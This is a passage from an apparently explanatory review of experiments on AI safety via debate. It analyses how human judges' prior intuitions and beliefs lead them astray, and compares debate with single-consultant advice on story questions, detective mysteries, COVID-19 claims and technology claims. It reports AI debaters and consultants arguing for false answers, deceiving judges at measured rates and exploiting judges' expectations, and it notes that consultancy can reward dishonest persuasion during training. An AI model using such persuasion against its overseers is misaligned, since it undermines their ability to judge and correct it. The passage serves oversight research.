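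The overlap also makes it hard to isolate the effect of intuition. If the honest debater leaves out the best quotation in the story and the judge, with little else to go on, follows a hunch, both tags apply, even though a better quotation might have led to the right verdict. So 29% is the share of wrongly judged debates in which intuition played some part. Better intuitions alone would probably have corrected a smaller share.

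The tally also doesn't give the chance that a false intuition will mislead a judge, because Michael and colleagues tagged only the failures. There may have been dozens of debates in which the honest side overcame a judge's false intuition, and others in which the honest side argued badly but a sound intuition led the judge to the right answer.

Some of the errors were probably not the judge's fault. In about 3 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the question had a false presupposition or the official answer was plainly wrong. One question was about the specialties of two doctors in a story called "Rx". The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", but the specialties in the story are medicine and surgery. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even a judge who knew the whole story would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the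 time. On a few questions, the distractor may have been as good an answer as the official one.

### Would other experiments find the same share?

Even if Michael and colleagues tagged every debate perfectly, 7 cases out of 24 would be compatible with a true share of about 15% to 49%. The share also depends on the tagging rules. If each wrong debate could have only one tag, and intuition kept its share of all tags, it would account for about 3 of the 24, or 12%. A team that recorded only the main cause of each error could therefore report from the same debates that intuition was a minor problem.

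How often judges are misled would also depend on the debaters' skill. Most of the people who argued in Michael and colleagues' study were students on New York University's debate team, who had practice at working out what a judge is ready to believe. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 in the same role did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one (87% compared with 74%). An AI debater that lies this badly won't often exploit a false intuition, however strongly the judge holds it. If judges made few intuition errors in debates between models of that generation, that would be weak evidence that their intuitions were good.

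Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters. For their human judges, they had GPT-4-Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. In tests with language-model judges, this kind of selection made judges less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness. So the models could find arguments that judges wrongly believed, but in a debate the opponent's arguments improved too. The debate result is an average over many questions, though, and the dishonest side could still gain more on a minority of questions where the distractor fits the judge's expectations.

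Khan and colleagues' debates always lasted three rounds, so their judges also couldn't make the mistake of stopping after one, which contributed to about a quarter of the wrong debates in Michael and colleagues' tally. A judge who stops that early never hears the reply to whatever first seemed right. Khan and colleagues also trained and tested 30 judges and kept only 21, partly based on the quality of their explanations. Skill also varied among Michael and colleagues' judges, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them.

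### How an undecided judge can be misled by intuition

Michael and colleagues' judges began within five points of 50% in 91% of the debates and within 15 points in 97%, so it is puzzling that false intuitions contributed to so many wrong verdicts.

The few judges who did lean one way can't explain it. They leaned in only about 14 of the 154 debates, and a small lean does little harm. With the evidence from the earlier probability example, a judge who starts out giving the correct answer a 35% chance reaches the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 76% for an undecided judge. Even if the judge in all 14 debates had leaned towards the distractor, a few of them heavily, this would add only two or three wrong verdicts.

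Another possibility is that the opening numbers mean very little. Besides the hand-picked transcripts, Michael and colleagues printed 20 randomly drawn ones, five each from human debate, AI debate, human consultancy and AI consultancy. In 19 of the 20, the judge opened at exactly 50%. Only the final probability counted towards the judges' score, so they had little reason to think hard about the opening one. A judge on a story called "Cosmic Yo-Yo" wrote, "Both seem equally plausible. Setting to equal odds." Others typed a joke or nothing. Some might have found that they favoured one answer if they had been required to choose.

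Judges applied other intuitions only after the debaters had described the story, as with the lighthouse judge's assumption about burned letters. In "The Five Hells of Orion", an alien named Hatcher holds a man named McCray prisoner, and the judge had to decide which feeling both of them had at least once, excitement or alarm. The judge opened at 50%, not yet knowing that McCray was in a cell. After one speech from each side, the judge reasoned that "logically he was not excited to be in a cell" and gave alarm a 99% probability.

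Alarm was the correct answer, but the judge reasoned poorly. The question was only whether McCray had felt excited at least once, which a prisoner might well have, and the dishonest debater had quoted a line in which McCray grins. If excitement had been the correct answer, the same common sense would have made the judge very confident in the wrong one.

A consultancy on "Manners and Customs of the Thrid" is a clearer example of a judge guessing at missing parts of a story. The question was why two prisoners, Jorgenson and Ganti, were not put to death. The correct answer was that nobody had ordered it. The distractor was that the prisoners had outsmarted their captors, an alien people called the Thrid, by making it seem a mistake to kill them. The judge started at 50%, and the consultant, defending the correct answer, began by explaining how Thrid government works. The judge then guessed that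 the leader probably had ordered the two killed and that something had prevented it, such as the prisoners outsmarting their captors.

The consultant had quoted nothing about an execution, but the wording of the question suggests one, and captured heroes in adventure stories tend to escape by being clever. The judge had written out the distractor as a working theory but still entered 50%. The judge then learned from further questions that the Thrid had declared both men insane and confined them to an island, and finished at 89% for the correct answer. A dishonest consultant would have had a much easier time arguing for the distractor, since the judge had already come up with that story.

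In "Jupiter's Joke", an expectation of this kind seems to have affected how the judge read a quotation. The debaters disagreed about what the title means. According to the official answer, the joke is that a court sends Casey Ritter to face Jupiter's supposedly deadly scorpion-like people, who turn out to be less dangerous than everyone thinks. The distractor was that the scorpion people are tricking Casey and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom. The honest debater quoted a line that the scorpions are not ferocious "if you just leave 'em alone". The judge noticed that the line comes long before Casey meets any scorpions, guessed that another character had said it and was mistaken, and moved to 65% for the distractor.

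This wasn't unreasonable, since the dishonest debater had quoted a scene in which the scorpions' queen screams and thrashes about. But anyone who expects giant scorpions to be monsters will find it easy to treat a reassuring line about them as a mistake, and would probably be slower to question a line that called them vicious. The honest debater then admitted misreading where the emeralds were hidden. The judge gave the distractor 90%, partly because the judge thought the honest side had lied twice, and partly because the distractor seemed the more reasonable account of the story. Michael and colleagues cite this debate as an example of an honest debater's misreading. They do not print the tags for individual transcripts, so intuition's role here is a matter of interpretation.

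Explaining away a single quotation can reverse a judge's verdict. Suppose two judges both report a prior of 50% for the correct answer. They read a quotation that is three times as likely to appear if the correct answer is true, then one from the other side that is twice as likely to appear if the distractor is true. The first judge weighs both quotations fairly and ends at 60% for the correct answer. The second explains away the first quotation, counting it as equally likely under either answer, and ends at 33%.

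Consultants can also argue from ideas about genre. For "The Desert and the Stars", one judge had to decide whether the highest position that any woman holds on a planet called Flamme is "servant" or "farmer". The judge opened at 59% for "farmer", writing "imma hope its farmer but we'll see". In all the other randomly drawn transcripts, the judge opened at 50%. The consultant, who was defending the correct answer, quoted several mentions of slave girls and serving maids, and added that the absence of women farmers fitted the misogyny of the 1960s. The judge ended at 98% for "servant". The remark about the 1960s supported the correct answer here, but a dishonest consultant could have made it about almost any story of that age, and the judge had no text to check it against.

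Judges can also choose the more natural story for reasons unrelated to how natural it is. In "Out of the Iron Womb!", the judge had to decide why someone is trying to kill a man named Bo. GPT-4 correctly argued that readers never find out. The distractor was that the killer was a business rival. A killer with a motive makes a more complete story, and the judge chose the rival with 99% confidence. But the judge's stated reason was that GPT-4 produced evidence only on request, which looked suspicious. Counting every wrong verdict for a natural-sounding answer as an intuition error would include this one, perhaps wrongly.

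Wrong answers have much less room to mislead judges when a sentence in the source explicitly states the correct one. The "Cosmic Yo-Yo" question asked what gave a woman named Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The wrong answer was that her rich grandfather had bought it for her, which is how people normally come to own things. The correct answer was that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The honest debater quoted a line that said this almost word for word, and the judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 50% to 85% in one round and finished at 99%. Questions about motives, feelings or the meaning of a title make up much of this material, and the source seldom has such a line for them.

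### The suspect whom readers accused

Detective stories come with tempting wrong answers because their writers plant clues that point to innocent people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates around four such stories. Readers on the website 5-Minute Mystery had voted on which suspects were guilty and which were innocent. For each story, Liu and colleagues paired the real culprit with the innocent suspect who had the highest score, calculated as guilty votes minus innocent votes.

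This tests temptation more directly than the test behind QuALITY's distractors, since readers who accused the rival had actually made the mistake. How tempting the rival was still depends on how many readers made it. In a story that nearly everyone solves, the most suspected innocent might have very few accusers. Like the untimed QuALITY readers, the voters had also read the story, so their votes reflect how they interpreted the clues, not what someone would guess before reading.

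In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the rival. Each side gave one speech to set the scene, one to make its argument and one to reply to the other side. Neither could invent facts. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge one debate each, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The judges had not read the story and could not question the debaters.

Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the rival's accuser did. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges in the two groups, so overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance. Human judges were right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates and 88% of Khan and colleagues' AI debates. The more tempting wrong answers may partly explain the lower accuracy, but Liu and colleagues' judges also had less practice, and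 the debaters had no tool for marking quotations as genuine.

Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time in the two stories where the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and 41% of the time in the two where that accuser always spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but their design can't establish that because each story used only one order. The second pair of stories may have had more convincing wrong answers. Either way, 59% of the people who judged that pair accused an innocent person after hearing the case against the real culprit.

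This doesn't show that the debates did harm, because every judge read one and there was no comparison group that saw only a summary of the facts. If 70% of people would have accused the rival after reading only the summary, debates that lowered this to 48% helped a good deal, but if people would have split evenly, the debates made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues mainly studied rhetoric. In most of the debates, they had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Both sides used them equally often, so their effects should roughly cancel out in the overall accuracy. This shift also doesn't measure the effect of a judge's prior beliefs. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because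 it is hard to manipulate through text alone, and they did not ask judges whom they suspected before the arguments began.

The explanations that 242 of these judges wrote give the best clue to how they went wrong. Judges who concentrated on physical evidence named the real culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This fits the idea that expectations mislead judges most when they have to interpret people. A judge who has read other mysteries can easily imagine why a disinherited nephew might be guilty, but needs details from this story to know whose boots match the footprints.

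The difference could have other explanations, however. Judges already convinced by the side accusing the culprit would naturally repeat that side's best points, which in a detective puzzle are often about physical evidence. Some stories' solutions may also have depended more on a physical clue than others. Liu and colleagues therefore call the finding an association and suggest testing whether judges do better when someone points them to the evidence.

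## What happens when human judges start with a firm belief?

Two research groups asked human judges what they believed before showing them any arguments, and recruited people with opposing beliefs in roughly equal numbers. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold strong views. Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In both experiments, judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

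### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose creators had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims for six properties, including whether a non-expert would find both "true" and "false" believable and whether a person's existing views could affect their first guess. The researchers then cut the list by hand to 121 claims. One was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Judges had to say whether a claim was true or false, so the distractor was the wrong verdict.

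The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other 34 were skeptical, meaning they believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

In each session, the judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant, and the judge could ask questions after each round. At the end, the judge gave a new verdict and rating. GPT-4o could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the wrong verdict. Judges saw the citations but not the pages.

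| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The skeptical judges began almost as accurate as the mainstream ones (62.0% against 64.2% in the debates), so they were not much more likely to start out wrong about a claim. Another of the claims was that men develop more antibodies than women, which general views about the pandemic don't settle. Such views can even mislead people whose general position is mainstream. A person who trusts masks may resist the true claim that cloth ones work less well, while a person who thinks masks are useless can accept it easily. Rahman and colleagues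 matched claims to the topics of the survey questions that each judge had answered, but they did not pick claims that the judge was likely to get wrong because of those views. The experiment therefore compares people who disagree about COVID-19 in general, and more than a third of first verdicts in both groups were wrong.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in each group. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while skeptical judges were only 4.7 points more accurate. That difference arose almost entirely because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also covers claims about climate change, and its abstract describes the mainstream advantage as "up to" 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims.

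The 4.7-point advantage for skeptical judges could easily be chance. The main text gives p = 0.2, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the same comparison. A simple test on the numbers in the table gives about p = 0.3, so the main text is probably right. It is also unclear whether debate's advantage differs between the groups. Rahman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for each judge giving several verdicts. Switching from consultancy to debate improved the odds of a right verdict 1.55 times as much for mainstream judges as for skeptical ones, but the 95% confidence interval (0.87 to 2.74) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

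The order of the sessions is a bigger problem for the comparison between protocols. All 68 judges did consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were both selected and practiced. Their first verdicts were only about two points more accurate than those in the consultancies, which suggests that selection barely improved their initial guesses about COVID-19. But the selected judges may well have been better at following an argument, and some of the 10-point gap in final accuracy could come from this difference.

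### When the consultant agrees with the judge

In a consultancy, the consultant may argue for the verdict the judge already favours. Rahman and colleagues split the sessions by whether the consultant did so and by whether the consultant was right.

| Consultant argues for | Sessions | Judges right before | Right after (all) | Right after (mainstream) | Right after (skeptical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
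| The judge's verdict, which is correct | 135 | 100% | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| The judge's verdict, which is wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| The opposite verdict, which is correct | 83 | 0% | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| The opposite verdict, which is wrong | 140 | 100% | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |

A judge's first verdict mattered. When the consultant argued for the wrong verdict, 49% of the judges who started out right finished right, compared with 19% of those who started out wrong. Part of this 30-point difference may come from the claims themselves, since judges probably found it easier to see through a bad argument on the claims they had guessed correctly.

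But the consultant mattered more than the judge's initial belief. Rahman and colleagues conclude that disagreement often made judges resist, yet judges switched to the consultant's side in about 133 of the 223 sessions where the two disagreed, or 60%. Across all 448 sessions, they finished on the consultant's side 73% of the time. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed with the judge, mostly because judges' first verdicts were right more often than not. A consultant who opposed one was therefore usually wrong, and judges often switched anyway.

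The table also suggests why consultancy harmed only the mainstream judges. When the consultant was right, mainstream judges finished at 86% and skeptical judges at 82%. When the consultant was wrong, the figures were 29% and 47%. Mainstream judges sided with the consultant in 78% of sessions and skeptical judges in 67%. People who doubt official health advice may also be slower to trust an AI adviser, which helps when the adviser is wrong half the time. In a debate, the same model argues for both verdicts, so a judge's general trust in AI favours neither, which would explain why the two groups did equally well in debates.

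### How a false general belief supports a specific falsehood

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues used only language models as judges, and they called measuring judges' prior beliefs a promising next step. For their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues wrote statements on ten topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic had a true and a false general statement. For example, one true statement was that humans have developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and its false counterpart was that they have not. For each topic, they also wrote ten pairs of specific statements for the debaters to defend, each with one true and one false statement.

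One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and later concluded the idea was not viable. Few people have an opinion on 1970s aviation policy, but anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false statement more natural, because there would have been nothing to ban.

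Suppose a judge gives a 20% chance that anyone has ever built a working supersonic airliner. The judge considers the ban 80% likely if someone has and 5% likely otherwise. The judge's probability for the ban is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%. If the honest debater convinces this judge that Concorde carried passengers, that probability rises to 80%, even if neither side offers any further evidence about the ban.

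In a debate that Carro and colleagues include in their paper, the honest debater brings up Concorde. The dishonest debater replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This reply is persuasive only to a judge who shares the false general belief, and that judge has no document to check it against.

The link between general and specific beliefs was weaker in practice than in this calculation. Across the human experiments, judges' first answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no link.

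### One verdict per person

Carro and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, but each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Judges picked a general statement, then a specific one, and rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, or the consultant, for three turns of up to 100 words each. Consultancy judges could question the consultant, but debate judges only read a finished transcript. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and dropped those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

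| General belief | Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| True | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| True | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, up from 38 before it. The improvement remains significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). In the consultancies, right answers fell from 41 to 39, a change that could easily be due to chance. No change within a single belief group is significant after correction. Judges with a false general belief improved a good deal after a debate, but they were still wrong more often than right.

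Before reading any arguments, judges in the debate group chose the correct answer 41.3% of the time, compared with 51.25% in the consultancy group. The researchers had randomly removed some participants where one belief group was too large, but 60% of the consultancy judges still held the true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate judges. This imbalance accounts for only about two percentage points of the gap. Most of the gap arose because judges with a false general belief guessed the specific answer correctly more often in the consultancy group (37.5%) than in the debate group (20.0%).

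A low starting score due to chance doesn't explain why the judges improved after debates. A group that starts below 50% on a question with two answers could improve just by guessing again, but new guesses would change right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. These judges changed only 4 of 38 right answers, while correcting 19 of 54 wrong ones.

Debate judges started about 10 points lower than consultancy judges, which complicates the comparison between the two. They finished 8.9 points higher, with a rough 95% interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Their gain from start to finish was 18.8 points larger, with a rough interval from 2 to 36. So the experiment gives good evidence that debate helped these judges and weaker evidence that it helped more than consultancy would have.

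### Does the correction carry over to a related question?

If a debate corrects a judge's general belief, the judge should also do better on other questions that depend on it. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different one from the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, a judge might have to say what happened in an accident in 2000. The true answer was that a commercial flight crashed and disrupted the market, and the false one was that a test flight showed that such aircraft were infeasible. A judge who had learned that Concorde carried passengers could work out which was true.

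Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so it just includes chance. The p-value is 1.0 after correction for multiple tests and would be about 0.14 without it. The rise from 50.6% is also hard to interpret because the second question was different and may have been easier. A group that answered the second question without reading any debate would have shown whether it was easier.

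Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carries over, because these judges did about as well as those who answered the question they had read about (58.4% against 57.6%). But the groups are too small to establish that they were equally accurate. The interval on the difference extends to a 13-point advantage for judges who answered the debated question, and a loss that large would cancel most of the 16-point gain from debate.

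The results within the belief groups are what we would expect if debates corrected general beliefs. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among people with a false general belief and slipped from 73% to 71% among people with a true one. But the group with false beliefs had only 48 people, so this result justifies little more than a larger test.

The design of the debates also made their effects unusually likely to carry over, because Carro and colleagues instructed both debaters to base every argument on their assigned general statement. This was partly to stop them from drifting towards the same position in different words. A debater free to choose its own arguments might have won on a narrow point about flight regulations, which a judge could accept without learning anything about the crash.

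### Why the gains differed in size

Debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment and by 7 in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. Much of the difference comes from the starting points, since judges who are wrong more often have more to gain. Debate removed a net 28% of judges' initial errors in the first experiment and 19% in the second. Carro and colleagues' judges were 57.6% accurate after a debate, which was still lower than the COVID-19 judges' accuracy before one.

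One reason may be that the debaters in the second experiment had to argue from memory, without sources, whereas GPT-4o could cite web pages for its claims about masks. If one side says that Concorde flew commercially and the other says that no such aircraft ever worked reliably, a judge without sources can only go by which claim sounds right, and that depends on the belief the debate is supposed to correct. But sources are not clearly an advantage when some of them are misinformation, because a link may make a wrong verdict about hydroxychloroquine look more credible.

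Some of the remaining errors may come from the statements themselves. Rahman and colleagues' claims came with verdicts based on scientific articles. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA and wrote false ones of similar length and detail, but no outside expert checked either kind. A well-informed judge might reasonably hesitate over the supersonic pair, for example. The "false" statement is partly true, because the United States did put public money into a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971. It is also odd to say that the ban held back an existing market, since the honest debater dated the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial flights to 1976.

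The experiments also have different statistical weaknesses. Carro and colleagues took only one verdict from each person, which avoided any effect of practice, but they had fewer than 50 people in each belief group. Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate sessions, but only 51 people judged them, about nine each. A few unusually good or bad judges can therefore shift the result more than they could if a different person had judged each session.

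The judges' beliefs also differed in firmness. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people's beliefs would be weak, noting that confirmation bias depends on how familiar people are with a subject. Their debate judges began with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100 in the specific answer. About half (45 of 92) had a false general belief that bore directly on the question, but they probably did not hold it firmly. Many of the COVID-19 judges probably did have firm beliefs, but those beliefs often had little bearing on the claim being debated. Neither group of researchers set out to recruit people who were firmly convinced and wrong about the question under debate, which is the most important case for the worry about priors. Some judges in the COVID-19 sessions did start out confident and wrong, and their results are better evidence about that case than the averages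 are.

### Confidence after the debate

A judge who stays wrong does less harm if they become unsure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. For comparison, judges who are right 60% of the time, as they were after consultancies, would score 0.33 if they always claimed to be 90% sure. Judges who are right 70% of the time, as they were after debates, would score 0.23 if they always claimed to be 85% sure. So judges were still overconfident after debates, particularly when they rated their confidence above 80, but less so than after consultancies.

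The ratings are not quite probabilities, though. Some judges gave less than 40% confidence to a verdict they had just chosen from two options, when a probability should be at least 50%. They may have meant that they knew little about the subject. Because the ratings are not quite probabilities, the comparison between protocols is more trustworthy than the comparison with 0.25.

Carro and colleagues found a similar difference between protocols. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in the consultancies and from 58 to 68 in the debates, but accuracy did not improve in the consultancies. A consultancy judge hears only one side and may assume there are no objections because no opponent raises any.

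Judges who were very confident after a debate were right somewhat more often. Carro and colleagues pooled their debate judges with others who had read a debate before a group discussion. Of all these judges, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. A supervisor could therefore improve accuracy by keeping only the most confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

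Such a filter might not remove the judges with false beliefs. After the debates, judges with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time, compared with 70% for judges with a true one, but they reported slightly higher confidence on average (70 versus 66).

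## Does debate help most when the true answer is counterintuitive?

Debate might help mainly when intuition points to the wrong answer, since a judge whose first guess is right doesn't need it. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy after a debate rose from 0% to 45% among judges who began with the wrong verdict and fell from 100% to 85% among those who began with the right one. This is weak evidence that debate helps most when intuition is wrong, because accuracy could not fall in the first group or rise in the second. If every judge had ignored the debaters and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen by 50 points in the first group and fallen by 50 in the second.

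The claim therefore needs a comparison with something that also changes judges' minds, such as random guessing or advice from a single consultant.

### How much of the gain comes from a low starting point?

A group's accuracy after a debate depends on how many wrong judges the debate corrects and how many right ones it reverses. If a share w of judges start out right, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − w) × correction rate − w × reversal rate

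In the COVID-19 debates, the judges' starting accuracy w was 63%, the correction rate was 45% and the reversal rate was 15%, which gives the gain of 7 points. If the judges had started at 30% with the same two rates, the gain would have been 27 points, even though the debates would have been no better at separating truth from falsehood.

At these rates, debate stops helping once about 75% of judges start out right, because more judges then switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That threshold is only a guide, since judges are probably harder to mislead on questions that most people answer correctly.

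Judges who change their minds without regard to the truth are as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. If they switch at rate s and a share w of them start out right, accuracy changes by s(1 − 2w), which is a gain whenever fewer than half start out right. In the technology debates of Carro and colleagues, 41.3% of the 92 judges started out right, and a quarter of the judges switched answers. Switching at that rate without regard to the truth would have raised accuracy by about 4 points, and if every judge had tossed a coin, it would have risen by about 9. The actual gain was 16 points, so the low starting point explains some of the gain but not most of it.

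The final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval from about 47% to 67%, so it doesn't establish that judges in this group do better than chance (50%) after a debate. The gap between their correction rate (35%) and their reversal rate (11%) is better evidence that they learned something, because a gap that large would be rare if judges switched answers blindly (p is about 0.01).

Carro and colleagues also had 232 people read a debate and answer again before joining a group discussion. Their accuracy started at 51%, so blind switching would not have helped them, and it rose to 59%. Together with the 92 judges, that makes 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (interval about 53% to 64%). This is much better evidence that debate takes people past chance. The correction rate was close to 35% in every group, but the reversal rate was 26% among the 105 people who were about to talk with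 two language models, compared with 11% among the others. They gave these answers before the discussion, so it isn't clear why that group did worse.

Debate also seemed to do more for people with a false general belief because more of them started out wrong. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose 24 points, compared with 9 for people with a true belief. But debate corrected a similar share of the judges who started out wrong, 13 of 36 (36%) among those with a false belief and 6 of 18 (33%) among those with a true one. If the people with a true belief had also started at 20% accuracy, they would have gained about 25 points at their own correction and reversal rates. Carro and colleagues caution that room for improvement may explain part of the difference.

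### Debate against a single adviser

Consultancy also changes judges' minds, so it is a fairer comparison than no help at all. The table gives correction and reversal rates for both human experiments. The counts are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported. For example, the share of skeptical judges who switched in the COVID-19 debates and the net change in their accuracy together determine how many switched each way.

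| Judges | Protocol | Wrong judges who ended right | Right judges who ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| COVID-19, skeptical | Debate | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| COVID-19, skeptical | Consultancy | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |
| Technology | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
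| Technology | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected judges who started out wrong about as often as consultancy did, but it led far fewer of those who started out right to reverse their answers. Among mainstream judges, the correction rates differed by one percentage point and the reversal rates by 23. Across all the COVID-19 sessions, the correction rates were 45% for debate and 46% for consultancy, and the reversal rates were 15% and 31%. Fewer reversals therefore account for nearly all of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy.

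Among mainstream judges, Rahman and colleagues found reversals in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Among skeptical judges, they found no significant difference between the protocols in how verdicts changed (p = 0.39). A simple test on skeptical judges' reversal rates alone gives about p = 0.1, so debate may also have reduced reversals in this group, but by less.

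Debate and consultancy had similar correction rates, but with about 170 wrong judges in each protocol, debate's true rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower than consultancy's. The data are still evidence against a large advantage for debate on counterintuitive questions.

The researchers selected the COVID-19 debate judges from the consultancy judges, so the debate judges may have been harder to talk out of a right answer. But the technology experiment used different people for each protocol and showed the same pattern, with a significant difference in reversals (p ≈ 0.001) but not in corrections. Selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

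Debate did help wrong judges in one way that verdict counts don't show. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by about 20 points after a consultancy but only about 10 after a debate, a difference Rahman and colleagues report as significant. A supervisor who checks uncertain verdicts would therefore be more likely to catch the wrong ones that came from a debate.

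### Why consultancy corrects so many wrong judges

For COVID-19 claims, consultancy's correction rate was 75% when the consultant argued for the truth and 19% when the consultant argued for the judge's mistaken belief. Consultants argued for the truth about half the time, so the overall rate was close to debate's 45%.

That average depends on how often the consultant is right. If the consultant argued for the truth 70% of the time and judges responded as they did in this experiment, consultancy would correct about 58% of wrong judges, well above debate's rate, and would match debate's overall accuracy of 70%. With an even more reliable consultant, consultancy would be more accurate than debate. Debate's advantage in these experiments therefore comes partly from their design, which has the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

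However, a supervisor may not know how reliable an AI system is. A consultant trained on human ratings might also be right on most questions but wrong where people's intuitions fail, because people rated the intuitive answer highly. An average reliability of 70% would then be a poor guide to how often the consultant is right on counterintuitive questions.

These results also matter for training, where the winning argument earns the reward. When judges started out wrong about COVID-19, neither protocol rewarded honesty. Consultants won 81% of the time when they argued for the falsehood and 75% when they argued for the truth, and the dishonest side won 55% of debates. When judges started out right, both protocols rewarded honesty, but debate did so much more strongly. Honest consultants won 90% of the time and dishonest ones 51%, while the honest side won 85% of debates.

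Judges rarely all start out wrong about a claim, and the share who start out right affects which side wins more debates. With correction and reversal rates of 45% and 15%, the honest debater wins most debates on a claim as long as at least 13% of judges start out right. With the rates from the 92 technology judges, the threshold is 27%. These thresholds would be reassuring if the rates were the same for every claim, but they probably vary, since a falsehood that nearly everyone believes at first is likely to be harder to dislodge than one that a third of people believe.

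### Judges who are confident and wrong

A judge who guesses and picks the wrong answer counts as initially wrong, but has no real belief to overcome. Rahman and colleagues therefore also divided the COVID-19 sessions by judges' confidence in their first verdict. The counts below are consistent with all the percentages they report.

| Initial confidence | Corrected by debate | Corrected by consultancy | p | Reversed by debate | Reversed by consultancy | p |
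|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% (16 of 26) | 53.6% (15 of 28) | 0.55 | 11.8% (4 of 34) | 40.7% (11 of 27) | < 0.01 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% (35 of 70) | 46.5% (33 of 71) | 0.67 | 20.2% (18 of 89) | 35.6% (31 of 87) | 0.02 |
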